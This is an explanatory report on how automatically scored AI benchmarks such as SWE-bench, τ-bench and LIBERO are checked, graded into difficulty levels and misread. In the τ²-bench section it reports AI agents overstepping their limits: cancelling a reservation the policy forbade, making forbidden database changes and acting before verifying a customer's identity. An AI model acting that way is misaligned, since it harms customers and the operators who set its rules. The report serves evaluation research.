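# Graded difficulty in automatically scored AI benchmarks

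## The parts of an automatically scored benchmark

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring attempts, that researchers use to compare AI systems and track progress. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) notes that decisions about funding, regulation and safety spending increasingly rest on such measurements. In many benchmarks, a program called the checker decides whether an attempt succeeded. Papers also call it a verifier, a grader or a scoring function. Many benchmarks also sort their tasks into levels. A level is a group of tasks, or a setting of a single task, that the designers mean to be harder than the level below it.

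### One task from start to score

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds its tasks from changes that programmers had already made to 12 popular open-source Python projects. Each task pairs an issue (a public bug report or feature request) with the pull request (the set of code changes) that resolved it. In one task, sympy-22714, a user of the symbolic mathematics library SymPy had turned off automatic evaluation of expressions and tried to create the point (1, 2). They got an error about imaginary coordinates, although neither coordinate was imaginary.

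The system under test receives the text of that issue as its instruction, along with all of SymPy's code as it stood before the repair. Most of the work can be finding the right place to edit. Jimenez and colleagues report that the average codebase has about 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, while the average repair edits about 33 lines.

A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during the test, opens files, runs its commands and returns the output. The score depends on both the model and the harness, and changing the harness can change it a great deal. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 passed 2.7% of tasks with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one.

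The attempt ends in a patch, a file that lists which lines to add and remove. For sympy-22714, a coding agent named CodeStory submitted a patch that makes SymPy check for imaginary coordinates only when automatic evaluation is on. The checker applies the patch to the old code, adds the test files that the developers changed in their own pull request, and runs them. Each test calls some part of the code and compares the result with an expected one. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair. Others pass on the old code and should still pass afterward, which shows that the patch hasn't broken the functions they test. The system never sees the tests, and its patch must pass all of them, as CodeStory's did.

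The last step is to average the results into a pass rate, the share of attempts that the checker accepts. With one attempt per task, the pass rate equals the percentage of tasks resolved, which is SWE-bench's main score. Other designers repeat each task, since the same system may pass on one run and fail on the next. The score then depends on how they combine the runs. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent that passes 75% of its attempts will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time.

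Other benchmarks for agents have much the same parts. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four components for each task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work: an instruction, a container that holds the files and software, a set of tests, and the task author's reference solution.

CodeStory's patch was still wrong. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) traced the bug to a function that extracts the imaginary part of a number. With automatic evaluation off, the function returns a value that Python treats as true whatever the number is, so every point triggers the safety check. The developers' repair explicitly tests whether the imaginary part is zero. CodeStory's patch skips the check, which lets SymPy create a point that does have an imaginary coordinate. None of the checker's tests tried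 to create such a point. The result was a false pass, meaning that the checker accepted an attempt that does not do what the task asks.

Such cases are a minority, but there are enough of them that they could change a close ranking. The checker runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests on patches accepted from three coding tools, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. They then generated more tests and inspected a sample of 77 suspicious patches by hand. They estimate, partly by extrapolating from that sample, that false passes had raised the reported scores by about six percentage points.

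### What each kind of checker can detect

The simplest checker compares a short answer with a stored one. It ignores how the answer was reached, so a lucky guess gets full credit. It can also be too strict. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results, the checker rejected "96.12" because the stored answer had more decimal places. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness. Looser matching can pass responses that should fail. In a small share of tasks on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the checker searches the response for a piece of text from the database, so an agent that prints the entire database passes (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*).

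Unit tests, which SWE-bench uses, run the submitted code on chosen inputs. Unlike a comparison with the developers' own patch, they accept any solution that behaves correctly on those inputs, but they miss errors that appear only on other inputs. KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, tests each program on random numbers but never varies the shape of the data or its layout in memory, and Zhu and colleagues found that it overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

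Tests can also require more than the instruction does. The task pylint-4551 asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type annotations. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name crashes before the tests check any behaviour. This is a false fail, in which the checker rejects an attempt that does what the task asks. The example comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software developers had screened for such faults in 2024. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and found material faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. Because the audit selected tasks that models tended to fail, this percentage does not apply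 to all 500.

For agents that act in a simulated environment, such as an airline's booking system or a computer desktop, the checker can inspect the final state. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the checker looks for the reservation in the database, so the agent cannot easily pass just by claiming success. The checker will miss side effects in any part of the environment it does not compare, so Zhu and colleagues recommend also comparing the parts that should have stayed unchanged. Checks can also fail when the environment changes. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, sent agents to live websites, and later changes to those sites broke 13 of its 46 tasks for the Chrome browser. This made one leading agent's score on the Chrome tasks 28 percentage points too low.

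Formal proof is the strictest form of automatic scoring. The system writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. A proof covers every case of the statement, so no inputs go untested. However, the program cannot confirm that the formal statement captures the problem people had in mind. If the translation into Lean drops a condition, a valid proof of the wrong theorem passes. A correct argument in ordinary mathematical prose receives no credit until somebody formalises it.

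### Why designers want automatic checks and levels

Anthropic's guide describes checks written in code as fast, cheap, objective and reproducible. Human experts remain the standard for quality, but they are slow and expensive. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) draws on a production record of 28,801 runs that cost $105,933 in agent fees, or under four dollars a run. Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, spent about $1,000 on one experiment in which an agent built and published an iPhone app, and researchers then had to read its logs. They concede that such experiments cannot rank systems cleanly, because the variation from run to run can exceed the difference between two agents. A shared checker applies the same standard to every system, whichever laboratory runs it.

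Automatic scoring narrows the choice of tasks, because designers who rely on it will favour tasks that can be specified precisely. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers can train a system towards any goal specified that precisely. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, asked outside contributors for automatically scored tasks in an early call that it has since replaced. However, it preferred a solid manual marking scheme to an unreliable automatic checker.

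Benchmark designers want levels of difficulty because a benchmark can't compare systems or show progress if every system passes every task or every system fails every task. SWE-bench has been near both extremes. In 2023 the best model in the original paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. By February 2026 the best score on the Verified subset was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, and OpenAI had begun to ask whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. For example, a set of tasks can't distinguish two coding agents that both resolve every sound task in it, however much they differ on harder work.

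Hard levels delay saturation, while easy levels keep the benchmark informative for weaker systems. This works well only if the tasks are spread along the difficulty scale. In its call, METR asked for a fairly even spread, reasoning that two clusters of tasks, one easy and one hard, would show rapid progress, then a long standstill, then rapid progress again, even if the underlying ability had risen steadily. METR also thought it simpler to start with hard tasks and make easier versions by adding guidance, supplying part of the solution or dropping requirements.

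The developers who screened SWE-bench Verified graded difficulty by estimating how long each repair would take a programmer. They put 196 tasks at under 15 minutes and 45 at more than an hour. Difficulty can also be derived from test results using item response theory, a statistical model that estimates test-takers' ability and task difficulty together.

### The reference run and the empty run

Before trusting any verdict on an AI system, designers can submit two attempts whose correct verdicts they already know. The reference run submits the reference solution, and if the checker accepts it, at least one solution works in the environment as shipped. The empty run submits nothing, and if the checker rejects it, passing requires at least some change to the starting state.

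SWE-bench's construction includes both controls. Jimenez and colleagues ran each candidate task's tests before and after applying the developers' repair, and kept the task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This step and earlier filters cut about 90,000 pull requests to 2,294 tasks.

τ-bench shows what an empty run can catch. Some of its airline tasks contain requests that the agent ought to refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the checker counts an unchanged database as success. Zhu and colleagues submitted empty responses and passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% of an agent built on the model GPT-4o. Refusing was the right outcome in those tasks. The trouble is that the checker has no means of telling a refusal based on the ticket rules from plain inactivity.

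These controls show little about how a checker will score real attempts, which differ from both the reference solution and the empty run. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues stress that a successful reference run does not prove that the checker would accept other valid solutions, and that a rejected empty run rules out only the crudest loophole. Sympy-22714 and pylint-4551 both have a working reference solution and tests that the untouched code fails, yet one let a false pass through and the other still produces false fails. The controls are still worth running, because the reference solution also failed on 14 of the 125 Terminal-Bench tasks that no system had honestly passed.

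### From verdict to meaning

A score can mislead even when the checker judges every attempt correctly. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. A SWE-bench score has little construct validity as a measure of programming skill if the model has memorised the repairs. OpenAI found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the task text, for at least some tasks. A score can also mislead because the tests cover only part of the ability. Programmers expect more of a patch than that it passes tests, and METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would not merge many of the patches that passed.

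Transfer is the degree to which a benchmark result predicts results under other, usually less structured, conditions. SWE-bench scores would transfer to a company's private code if higher-scoring systems also fixed more of the company's bugs. When transfer is poor, the benchmark can understate what a system can do. A limit on web requests or a login puzzle meant to keep out bots can end an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded, and the checker records a failure. When Kapoor and colleagues allowed people to step in at such obstacles, their agent got its app into Apple's store with one avoidable intervention.

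For a benchmark with levels, both ideas become questions about each level. One is what the level measures, beyond the fact that fewer systems pass it. The other is what passing it predicts about work that no checker will score.

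## Why checkable failures can make systems look more robust than they are

A high pass rate is an unreliable sign of robustness, which is continued success when the wording, the environment, the opposition or the random course of a run changes. The failures a program can detect tend to be plain ones, such as a crash, a wrong number or a missing booking, so they are not a random sample of the failures that occur. When a benchmark records mostly plain failures, its results can fall into clear passes and clear failures, with little in between, even if the underlying behaviour varies by degrees.

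### How a benchmark selects what it counts

Each task in τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, comes with a stored record of the database state a correct agent would produce. Im (2026) points out in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* that a working customer service usually has no such record, because nobody has decided in advance how each request should end. Requests with an unclear or disputed outcome are therefore hard to turn into benchmark tasks, so such benchmarks don't measure how agents handle them.

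Even among the tasks a benchmark includes, only the failures that the checker looks for count. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) gives an example from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Two robot-control models passed 49 and 50 of their 50 attempts at turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it. LIBERO's checker tests whether the robot reached the goal and ignores how hard it pushed, so the pass rates don't reflect excessive force. When Mensah and Kress-Gazit measured contact force, 42 of the 49 successes and 47 of the 50 exceeded 140 newtons, a limit they took from a technical specification for robots that work beside people. Every violation happened while a robot finger was pressing the stove button. Many were brief, but 15 and 12 of the successes still broke a looser rule that allowed half a second above 140 newtons and nothing above 280. Whether a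 hard press matters depends on where the robot will work.

The scoring rule can also reward behaviour that would do harm elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues note that always guessing raises a model's accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions but makes it worse at supporting clinical decisions.

Finally, the checker compares an outcome that may vary continuously, such as a mug's position, with a threshold and records a pass or a fail.

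The combined effect of these steps depends on how many accepted outputs are usable and how many rejected ones are. Call an output usable if it would serve the person who asked for it. Then

P(usable) = P(pass) × P(usable given pass) + P(fail) × P(usable given fail).

This identity holds for any checker. The first product is the share of outputs that are usable and that the checker accepts. The second is the share of false fails. An evaluator can drop the second product if the checker never rejects a usable output, or if the user will discard every rejected output. The usable share then cannot exceed the pass rate, and every false pass lowers it. If people can still use some of the outputs that a strict checker rejects, dropping the second product understates the system's usable share.

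### What a correct final state can hide

Im's study provides numbers for the identity. In τ²-bench, an agent deals with airline or retail customers, played by another language model, and must follow a written policy. Im ran two agent models on 90 tasks several times each, which produced 2,160 conversations. The benchmark's checker compared the final database with the stored one. Im also used an LLM judge as an alternative, a language model that reads the transcript and returns a pass or a fail. Im and a colleague then labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the checker's or the judge's verdicts.

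The checker accepted 53.4% of the conversations. From the human labels, Im estimates that false passes made up 7.0% of all conversations and false fails 11.2%, so about 87% of the accepted conversations and 24% of the rejected ones were correct. Adding the two groups of correct conversations gives a true success rate of about 58%, slightly above the pass rate. Counting only the accepted ones would give 46%. By these estimates, nearly one verdict in five was wrong, but the pass rate was still close to the true rate because the two kinds of error partly cancelled out. The calculation is rough because it combines a full count with estimates from a small weighted sample.

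The most serious failures in the study were forbidden changes to the database, which human labelers confirmed in 11 conversations. In one, a customer asked an airline agent to cancel a reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel, and the agent did so. The benchmark's checker marked all 11 as failures because the altered database did not match the stored one. The LLM judge, reading polite, smooth exchanges, passed all 11, and it still passed 10 when Im gave it the full transcripts. A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six. With the policy document in its prompt, it caught all 11 but also rejected 40 of the 55 conversations that the human labelers had found correct in every respect.

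The checker does not detect policy violations that leave the database in the correct final state. Im cites work by Rabinovich and colleagues on the same airline tasks, in which 8 to 17% of the calls that changed the database broke the policy although the final state was correct. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how this can happen in the retail tasks. In three of 1,368 runs, the agent made two changes to an order in a sequence that the policy forbids. The permitted sequence would have produced the same final database, so all three runs received full marks.

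Three runs is a small number, but the agents broke another rule far more often. The policy allows at most one tool call at a time, and they made several at once in 20.6% of the retail turns in which they used tools and 34.5% of the airline ones. A customer might never notice that. It matters more whether an agent verifies identity before it acts, and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports that none of the retail tasks' written assertions tests this. An agent that changes an order before confirming who is asking will reach the right final state whenever the customer is genuine, but it would also change the order for an impostor. Passing a test with a genuine customer is therefore weak evidence that the agent is robust to adversaries.

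### Near-identical outcomes on either side of a threshold

Mensah and Kress-Gazit built SPECOLA to measure by how much a robot passes or fails. An evaluator writes the goal as a formula about positions, angles or forces, and the software computes a signed margin at every moment, positive when the goal holds and negative when it doesn't. If the goal has several conditions, the overall margin is that of the worst one. If a condition must hold throughout a period, the margin is the lowest value within it. (The two researchers call this margin a robustness score. It measures distance from a threshold, and it doesn't by itself show whether success would survive a change of conditions.)

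One LIBERO task is to put a chocolate pudding in a basket. A model called VLA-Adapter passed 46 of 50 attempts, and another, OpenVLA, passed 26. The verdicts are right in the clearest cases. In one, the pudding lies well inside the basket, with a margin of 57.9 mm, and in another the robot has put a carton of juice in the basket instead, with a margin of −448.5 mm. Verdicts near the threshold mean much less. VLA-Adapter's narrowest success had a margin of 0.056 mm, and OpenVLA's nearest miss had a margin of −14.9 mm. In both, the pudding sits slightly inside the basket and away from the middle, and the gap between them is smaller than the pudding's width. The pass rate still counts one as a success and the other as a failure, the same difference it records between the two clearest cases.

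Such verdicts can change how two models compare. In another task, the robot must put two mugs on two plates, and the checker requires the centre of each mug to be within 30 mm of the centre of its plate. VLA-Adapter passed all 50 attempts. π0.5 passed 45, and all five of its failures came within 4 mm of the threshold. Mensah and Kress-Gazit found that both mugs were resting on their plates in all five, which is all the written instruction requires. Counting those attempts as successes raises π0.5 from 90% to 100% and removes the difference between the two models.

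This threshold made π0.5 look worse than it was, but on the same task, the timing of the check made another model, OpenVLA-OFT, look better. LIBERO stops an attempt as soon as the goal holds. Mensah and Kress-Gazit took OpenVLA-OFT's 47 successes, replayed each exactly, and let the robot continue for one more second. The goal held for the whole second in only 16 of them. In one attempt, the checker had recorded success while the gripper still held the mug against the plate, and the robot then lifted the mug by 26.5 mm. In the other 31 attempts, the robot might still have put the mug down properly a little later, so they can't all be counted as failures. But a checker that stops as soon as the goal holds cannot distinguish a mug that the robot has put down from one that only touched the plate briefly.

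### Spectrum bias, from medical tests to fault detectors

A related problem in medicine is spectrum bias, in which a diagnostic test seems more accurate than it is because it was tried only on clear-cut cases. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the problem to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed that a study can misrepresent how a test will perform in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people with and without the disease. Ransohoff and Feinstein did not use the term "spectrum bias", which came from later writers.

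Doctors diagnose many diseases when a continuous measurement, such as blood glucose, crosses a cut-off. Every measurement contains some error, which rarely changes the result for a person far from the cut-off, but even a small error can change it for a person close to it. A test will therefore look accurate if the study contains few borderline people. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test tried at an antenatal clinic, where the women are either plainly pregnant or accompanying someone who is. In the wider community, some women will be in the first days of pregnancy, so the same test will miss more pregnancies.

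Usher-Smith and colleagues show the size of the effect with simulated populations in which 20% of people had a disease. When the underlying trait varied along a single continuum, the test's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease who test positive) was 85% and its specificity (the share of people without it who test negative) was 95%. When most people fell into two well-separated groups, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 99%. They also describe an imaginary doctor who reads two reports on a test for bacterial infection. One compares patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic and gives 97% for both measures. The other covers the general population and gives a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If a tenth of the doctor's patients with symptoms of infection have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of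 bacterial infection according to the first report and 50% according to the second.

Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, measured the effect on real samples. They took blood from 856 residents of a German district and compared several commercial and in-house antibody tests with a laboratory assay that shows whether the blood neutralises the virus. Then, following a rule set in advance, they removed the 241 samples with intermediate assay values and recalculated the results. The sensitivity of the four main tests rose by between two and nearly ten percentage points, reaching 100% for one of them. The results on the trimmed set closely resembled the manufacturers' published figures.

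An AI developer can make the same mistake with a detector, a program that scores how likely each output is to be faulty. In an invented example, the scores of sound outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). Scores for blatant faults, such as code that crashes, follow N(3,1). Scores for subtle faults, such as code that mishandles one rare input, follow N(0.5,1).

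A common measure of such a detector is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of faults caught against the share of sound outputs wrongly flagged as the alarm threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty output scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When both groups' scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and their means differ by d, the area is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This gives Φ(2.12), or 0.98, for blatant faults and Φ(0.35), or 0.64, for subtle ones. If 80% of the faults are subtle, the overall area is the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.98, or about 0.71. The last column of the table shows the results if the developer set the alarm at a score of 1.5, where about 7% of sound outputs would trigger it.

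| Faults in the test set | Area under the ROC curve | Share of faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| All blatant | 0.98 | 93% |
| All subtle | 0.64 | 16% |
| 80% subtle, 20% blatant | 0.71 | 31% |

A developer who takes the benchmark's verdicts as the truth will measure the first row, because the checker catches the crashes and misses the rare inputs. The missed faults end up among the accepted outputs, which the developer counts as sound, but they barely affect the measurement. A blatant fault outscores a subtle one 96% of the time, so even if a fifth of the supposedly sound outputs contain subtle faults, the measured area still rounds to 0.98. Collecting more data of the same kind won't reveal the problem, so someone has to find subtle faults by other means and add them to the test set.

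### One average, two kinds of reliability

Average scores can also hide inconsistency across repeated attempts, even if every verdict is right. Two systems might each score 50%, one by always solving the same half of the tasks and the other by solving every task on half of its attempts. With one run per task, both would produce a similar list of passes and fails, so nobody could tell them apart.

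Repeated runs distinguish the two systems. The first solves the same 50% of the tasks in all eight runs. The second has a 50% chance of solving each task on each run, so it solves a given task in all eight with probability 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. Users could learn which tasks to give the first system, but they would have to check the second system's work on every task. However, the second system solves about 99.6% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, so it is more useful when errors are easy to spot and tasks are easy to retry.

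τ-bench introduced a measure of the first kind of performance, written pass^k, which is the chance that a system solves a task in all of k independent runs, averaged over the tasks. If a system succeeds in c of n runs on a task, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. For seven successes in eight runs, the estimate is 87.5% for one run, 75% for two in a row and zero for all eight. For a benchmark with an average pass rate of p, the all-k-runs figure always lies between p^k, where every task is equally uncertain, and p, where each task either always passes or never does. The two imaginary systems are at these limits.

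Demonstrating very high reliability takes many runs. A system that succeeds on 99% of runs will get through a hundred in a row only about 37% of the time, which matters for an agent that handles hundreds of requests a day. If a system completes n independent runs without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing 99% reliability therefore takes about 300 clean runs, and showing 99.9% takes about 3,000. The checker has to be that reliable too. If it wrongly rejects one good attempt in a hundred, a flawless system will appear to fail 1% of the time. Kapoor and colleagues caution that a single success under favourable conditions may prove that a task is feasible but reveal little about a typical attempt.

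### When the scene changes

Eight runs of the same task measure only the random variation between runs, since the wording and the environment stay the same. LIBERO is an example of how much a fixed environment can hide. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, reports that LIBERO scores now cluster near the ceiling, with several models between 97% and 99%. Some of those models never trained on general robot data before they learned LIBERO's tasks, so the benchmark can no longer show what such training adds.

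Models score much lower on two perturbation suites, which change the test scenes systematically. In LIBERO-PRO, OpenVLA and π0, which both score above 90% on the standard tasks, fell to 0% when the designers moved objects slightly from their training positions. π0.5 did better but still scored only 38% on one group of tasks. LIBERO-Plus tests models including OpenVLA-OFT and π0 under seven kinds of change. A different camera angle or starting pose for the robot cut success from about 95% to under 30%, and many models largely ignored the written instruction. A model that ignores its instruction can still do well on the standard tasks if the scene alone is enough to determine the task.

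The standard LIBERO scores were accurate for the scenes that LIBERO contains. A high score meant that the model could do those tasks in those positions, and readers who took it as a sign of general skill inferred more than the test supported. The suites' scores also need careful reading, because their designers chose which disturbances to apply. A household robot might meet milder or worse ones, so neither 0% nor 30% estimates how often a model would fail in someone's kitchen.

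Benchmarks can vary the conditions and still score automatically. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests whether models can call software tools when tool names become obscure, requests become indirect, or tools return damaged or contradictory results. Each disturbance is applied at several strengths, and fixed code scores every attempt without an LLM judge. The seven models tested scored high under clean conditions but substantially lower on the 15,456 disturbed tasks, with the largest drops when the tools' results were unreliable. Combined disturbances also had effects that could not be predicted from each one alone. An automatic checker can therefore detect a lack of robustness when designers build the variation into the tasks.

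### What checkable failures do well

The alternatives to checkable failures have faults of their own. Im's LLM judge was consistent, returning the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice. But it agreed with the benchmark's checker on only 56.2% of conversations, and it passed 92.3% of those the checker had failed. The checker matched human labels on task correctness about 82% of the time, compared with 58% for the judge.

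Human judgement is also hard to reproduce when the criterion is loose, and it leaves more room for disagreement than a database mismatch does. Im's two annotators agreed in 65% of conversations on whether the agent had followed the policy. After they met and narrowed the question to whether the final state complied, agreement rose to 74%.

A benchmark can undercount failures and still rank systems correctly. Suppose that one system passes 80% of tasks and another 60%, and that 90% of what each passes is usable. The usable shares are then 72% and 54%, and the order holds. The order can change when the systems fail in different ways. If only 70% of the first system's accepted outputs are usable, perhaps because its developers trained it heavily against similar checkers, and 95% of the second's are, the shares become 56% and 57%. A ranking is therefore most trustworthy when the gap is large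 and the systems fail in similar ways. Kapoor and colleagues argue for evaluations in less controlled settings, but they also cite the statistician David Donoho, who credits shared benchmarks with much of machine learning's success over the past 50 years.

Strict checks also make systems look worse than they are. In Im's estimates, false fails outnumbered false passes. Im also cites AgentRewardBench, a study of 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents in which rule-based checkers under-reported success compared with expert labels. Sometimes the agent's rules are at fault. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies seven of τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks in which the policy is ambiguous and the stored answer is not the only correct one. A later release, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 tasks, including all seven. It left one policy clause unchanged but allows a workaround in one task that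 rests on that clause and refuses it in another. An agent that failed such a task may have read the policy reasonably.

Incidental obstacles such as login puzzles lower scores for a different reason. Kapoor and colleagues connect this to benchmarks measuring average performance without help. Someone who wants early warning of what AI systems can do cares more about the best performance they can reach with enough money and a person to clear obstacles unrelated to the skill. A benchmark can overstate a system's reliability while understating its best performance.

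### When clean separation is real

Some outcomes are binary. A formal proof, for example, either follows from the axioms or doesn't. Usher-Smith and colleagues make the equivalent point for medicine, where a test's measured accuracy doesn't depend on the mix of patients only if two conditions hold. The disease must be truly present or absent, or the test perfect, and errors must be equally likely in people with and without the disease. They add that real tests rarely meet these conditions.

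When outcomes vary by degree, passes and failures are clearly separated only to the extent that few cases lie near the threshold. Evaluators can test this by loosening or tightening the threshold slightly. If the pass rates barely change, the result does not depend on the exact threshold. π0.5's score on the mug task does depend on it, since a few more millimetres would have turned five failures into passes.

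Repeated runs provide another test. If the share of tasks passed in all eight runs is close to the ordinary pass rate, most tasks either always pass or never do, and which ones pass is a stable property of the system under those conditions. To find out whether the result holds more widely, the evaluator has to vary the wording and surroundings of the tasks. None of this would expose misconduct that the checker cannot detect, so someone also needs to examine a sample of the accepted attempts.

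A test can remain accurate when the sample includes difficult cases. In Einhauser and colleagues' study of antibody tests, Roche's test for antibodies to the virus's spike protein correctly identified 97.2% of the neutralising samples and 99.7% of the others, even with borderline cases included. Removing those cases improved its sensitivity by only two percentage points, so very little of its apparent accuracy came from the choice of samples.

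## Building difficulty levels into the tasks

Designers can find out where a system stops succeeding by changing a task in measured steps while keeping an answer that a program can check. They can enlarge the problem, withhold guidance, disturb the surroundings or rewrite the question. Each method turns a task with a working checker into a series of settings, numbered from easy to hard. The number records only what the designer changed, so it takes test results to show whether a higher setting is harder, and harder in the same way. (Designers can also leave tasks as they are and sort them by how long people take to complete them.)

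### Larger problems

A size parameter is a number that sets how big a problem is, such as the number of objects in a logic puzzle. The designer writes the rules once, and a program generates puzzles of any chosen size and works out the answers for the checker.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo live in three houses in a row, and one keeps a cat, one a dog and one a fish. The solver must say who lives in each house and with which pet. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to place the people and 6 ways to place the pets, which makes 36 possible arrangements. A larger version adds a fourth house, a neighbour called Dan and a rabbit, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 possible arrangements. The table shows how many arrangements remain as the solver applies each clue.

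| Clue | Three houses | Four houses |
|---|---|---|
| No clues yet | 36 | 576 |
| Ben lives in the second house | 12 | 144 |
| Ana lives somewhere to the left of Cleo | 6 | 72 |
| The cat lives next door to Ana | 2 | 24 |
| The dog does not live with Ana | 1 | 16 |
| Dan lives in the fourth house | – | 4 |
| The rabbit lives with Dan | – | 1 |

The first four clues leave only one possible arrangement in the small puzzle but 16 in the large one. If the generator stored one of those 16 as the answer, the checker would wrongly fail the other 15. The generator therefore has to keep adding clues until only one arrangement remains.

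The number of arrangements measures the work of a solver who tries them all, which a good solver never does. The clue about Dan's house eliminates three-quarters of the remaining arrangements, so a puzzle with more clues can be easier than one with fewer. The method fails when a larger puzzle doesn't require more reasoning. For example, a generator could produce a ten-house puzzle that needs no reasoning because the clues state where everybody lives.

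When the solution is a sequence of moves, the length of the shortest solution is another measure of size. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) uses it to grade several puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap ends of a line in at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 24 for four of each colour and 35 for five. An extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves, while an extra checker of each colour increases it by much less. A simulator plays through the proposed moves and accepts any legal sequence that reaches the goal, so the designers don't need to store an answer.

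### Less guidance

A designer can also keep the problem the same and vary how much help comes with it. This suits tasks with separable steps, because the designer can supply the result of a step or leave it out. CORE-Bench, the benchmark on reproducing published research, has three such levels. At the easy level, the agent receives the output of a completed run of the paper's code and only has to find the right figures in it. At the medium level, it receives the code and a Dockerfile, a file of instructions for setting up the required software, and has to run the code itself. At the hard level, it gets no Dockerfile, so it must also install the software and work out the right commands. The questions and correct answers are the same at every level.

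Since the levels differ only in the help they give, a gap in pass rates between two levels points to the step where an agent has trouble. An agent that passes at the medium level and fails at the hard one probably struggles with installation or with choosing commands. But the levels also test different skills. Finding a figure in a results file has little in common with repairing a software installation, so an agent that gets better at repairs will pass at harder levels without getting better at finding figures.

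Withholding help makes a task harder only for a system that needs the help. Shojaee and colleagues gave language models the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping puzzles with and without a complete algorithm. With the algorithm in the prompt, a model only had to carry out the steps, yet success still fell to almost nothing at about the same puzzle size as without it. The models may have already learned the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, which is a famous puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues reply that Checker Jumping is probably less familiar and shows the same pattern, and they conclude that the models had trouble carrying out long procedures. Under either explanation, the two versions were about equally hard for these models, even though they look like separate difficulty levels.

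### Stronger disturbances

The perturbation suites for LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, change the scene around the robot. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead grades disturbances to the robot's own equipment. Each disturbance changes one of eleven properties of the hardware and its set-up, such as the angle of a fixed camera, the calibration between camera and arm, or the wear on the gripper pads. Each property has five severity levels, which for the camera angle are turns of 2, 5, 10, 15 and 25 degrees. The instruction, objects, starting positions and checker stay the same. Nine models made a total of 881,500 attempts, 500 for each combination of model, property, level and group of tasks.

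Eight of the models ran on every group of tasks. Their combined success rate fell from 93.2% without a disturbance to 91.4% at level 1, 84.5% at level 2, 76.7% at level 3, 59.1% at level 4 and 50.9% at level 5.

These averages combine very different disturbances. At level 3, success ranged from 44.8% when the camera moved to a new position to 93.1% when the model received a noisy report of the arm's position. The second figure is almost the undisturbed rate, but two of the models, NORA and MolmoAct, never use the reported position. All five levels of this disturbance are the same task for them, so their scores don't show robustness to it.

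Scores at the upper levels can also run into a floor effect, where they are so close to zero that they can't fall much further. NORA failed every attempt in three of the four task groups when the camera moved to its level 4 position, so level 5 could not show whether a larger move would do more harm in those groups. Cui and colleagues report that floor effects at level 5 compress the differences between disturbances. Average success under four of the disturbances was between 28% and 33% at that level, although the averages had been much further apart at level 3.

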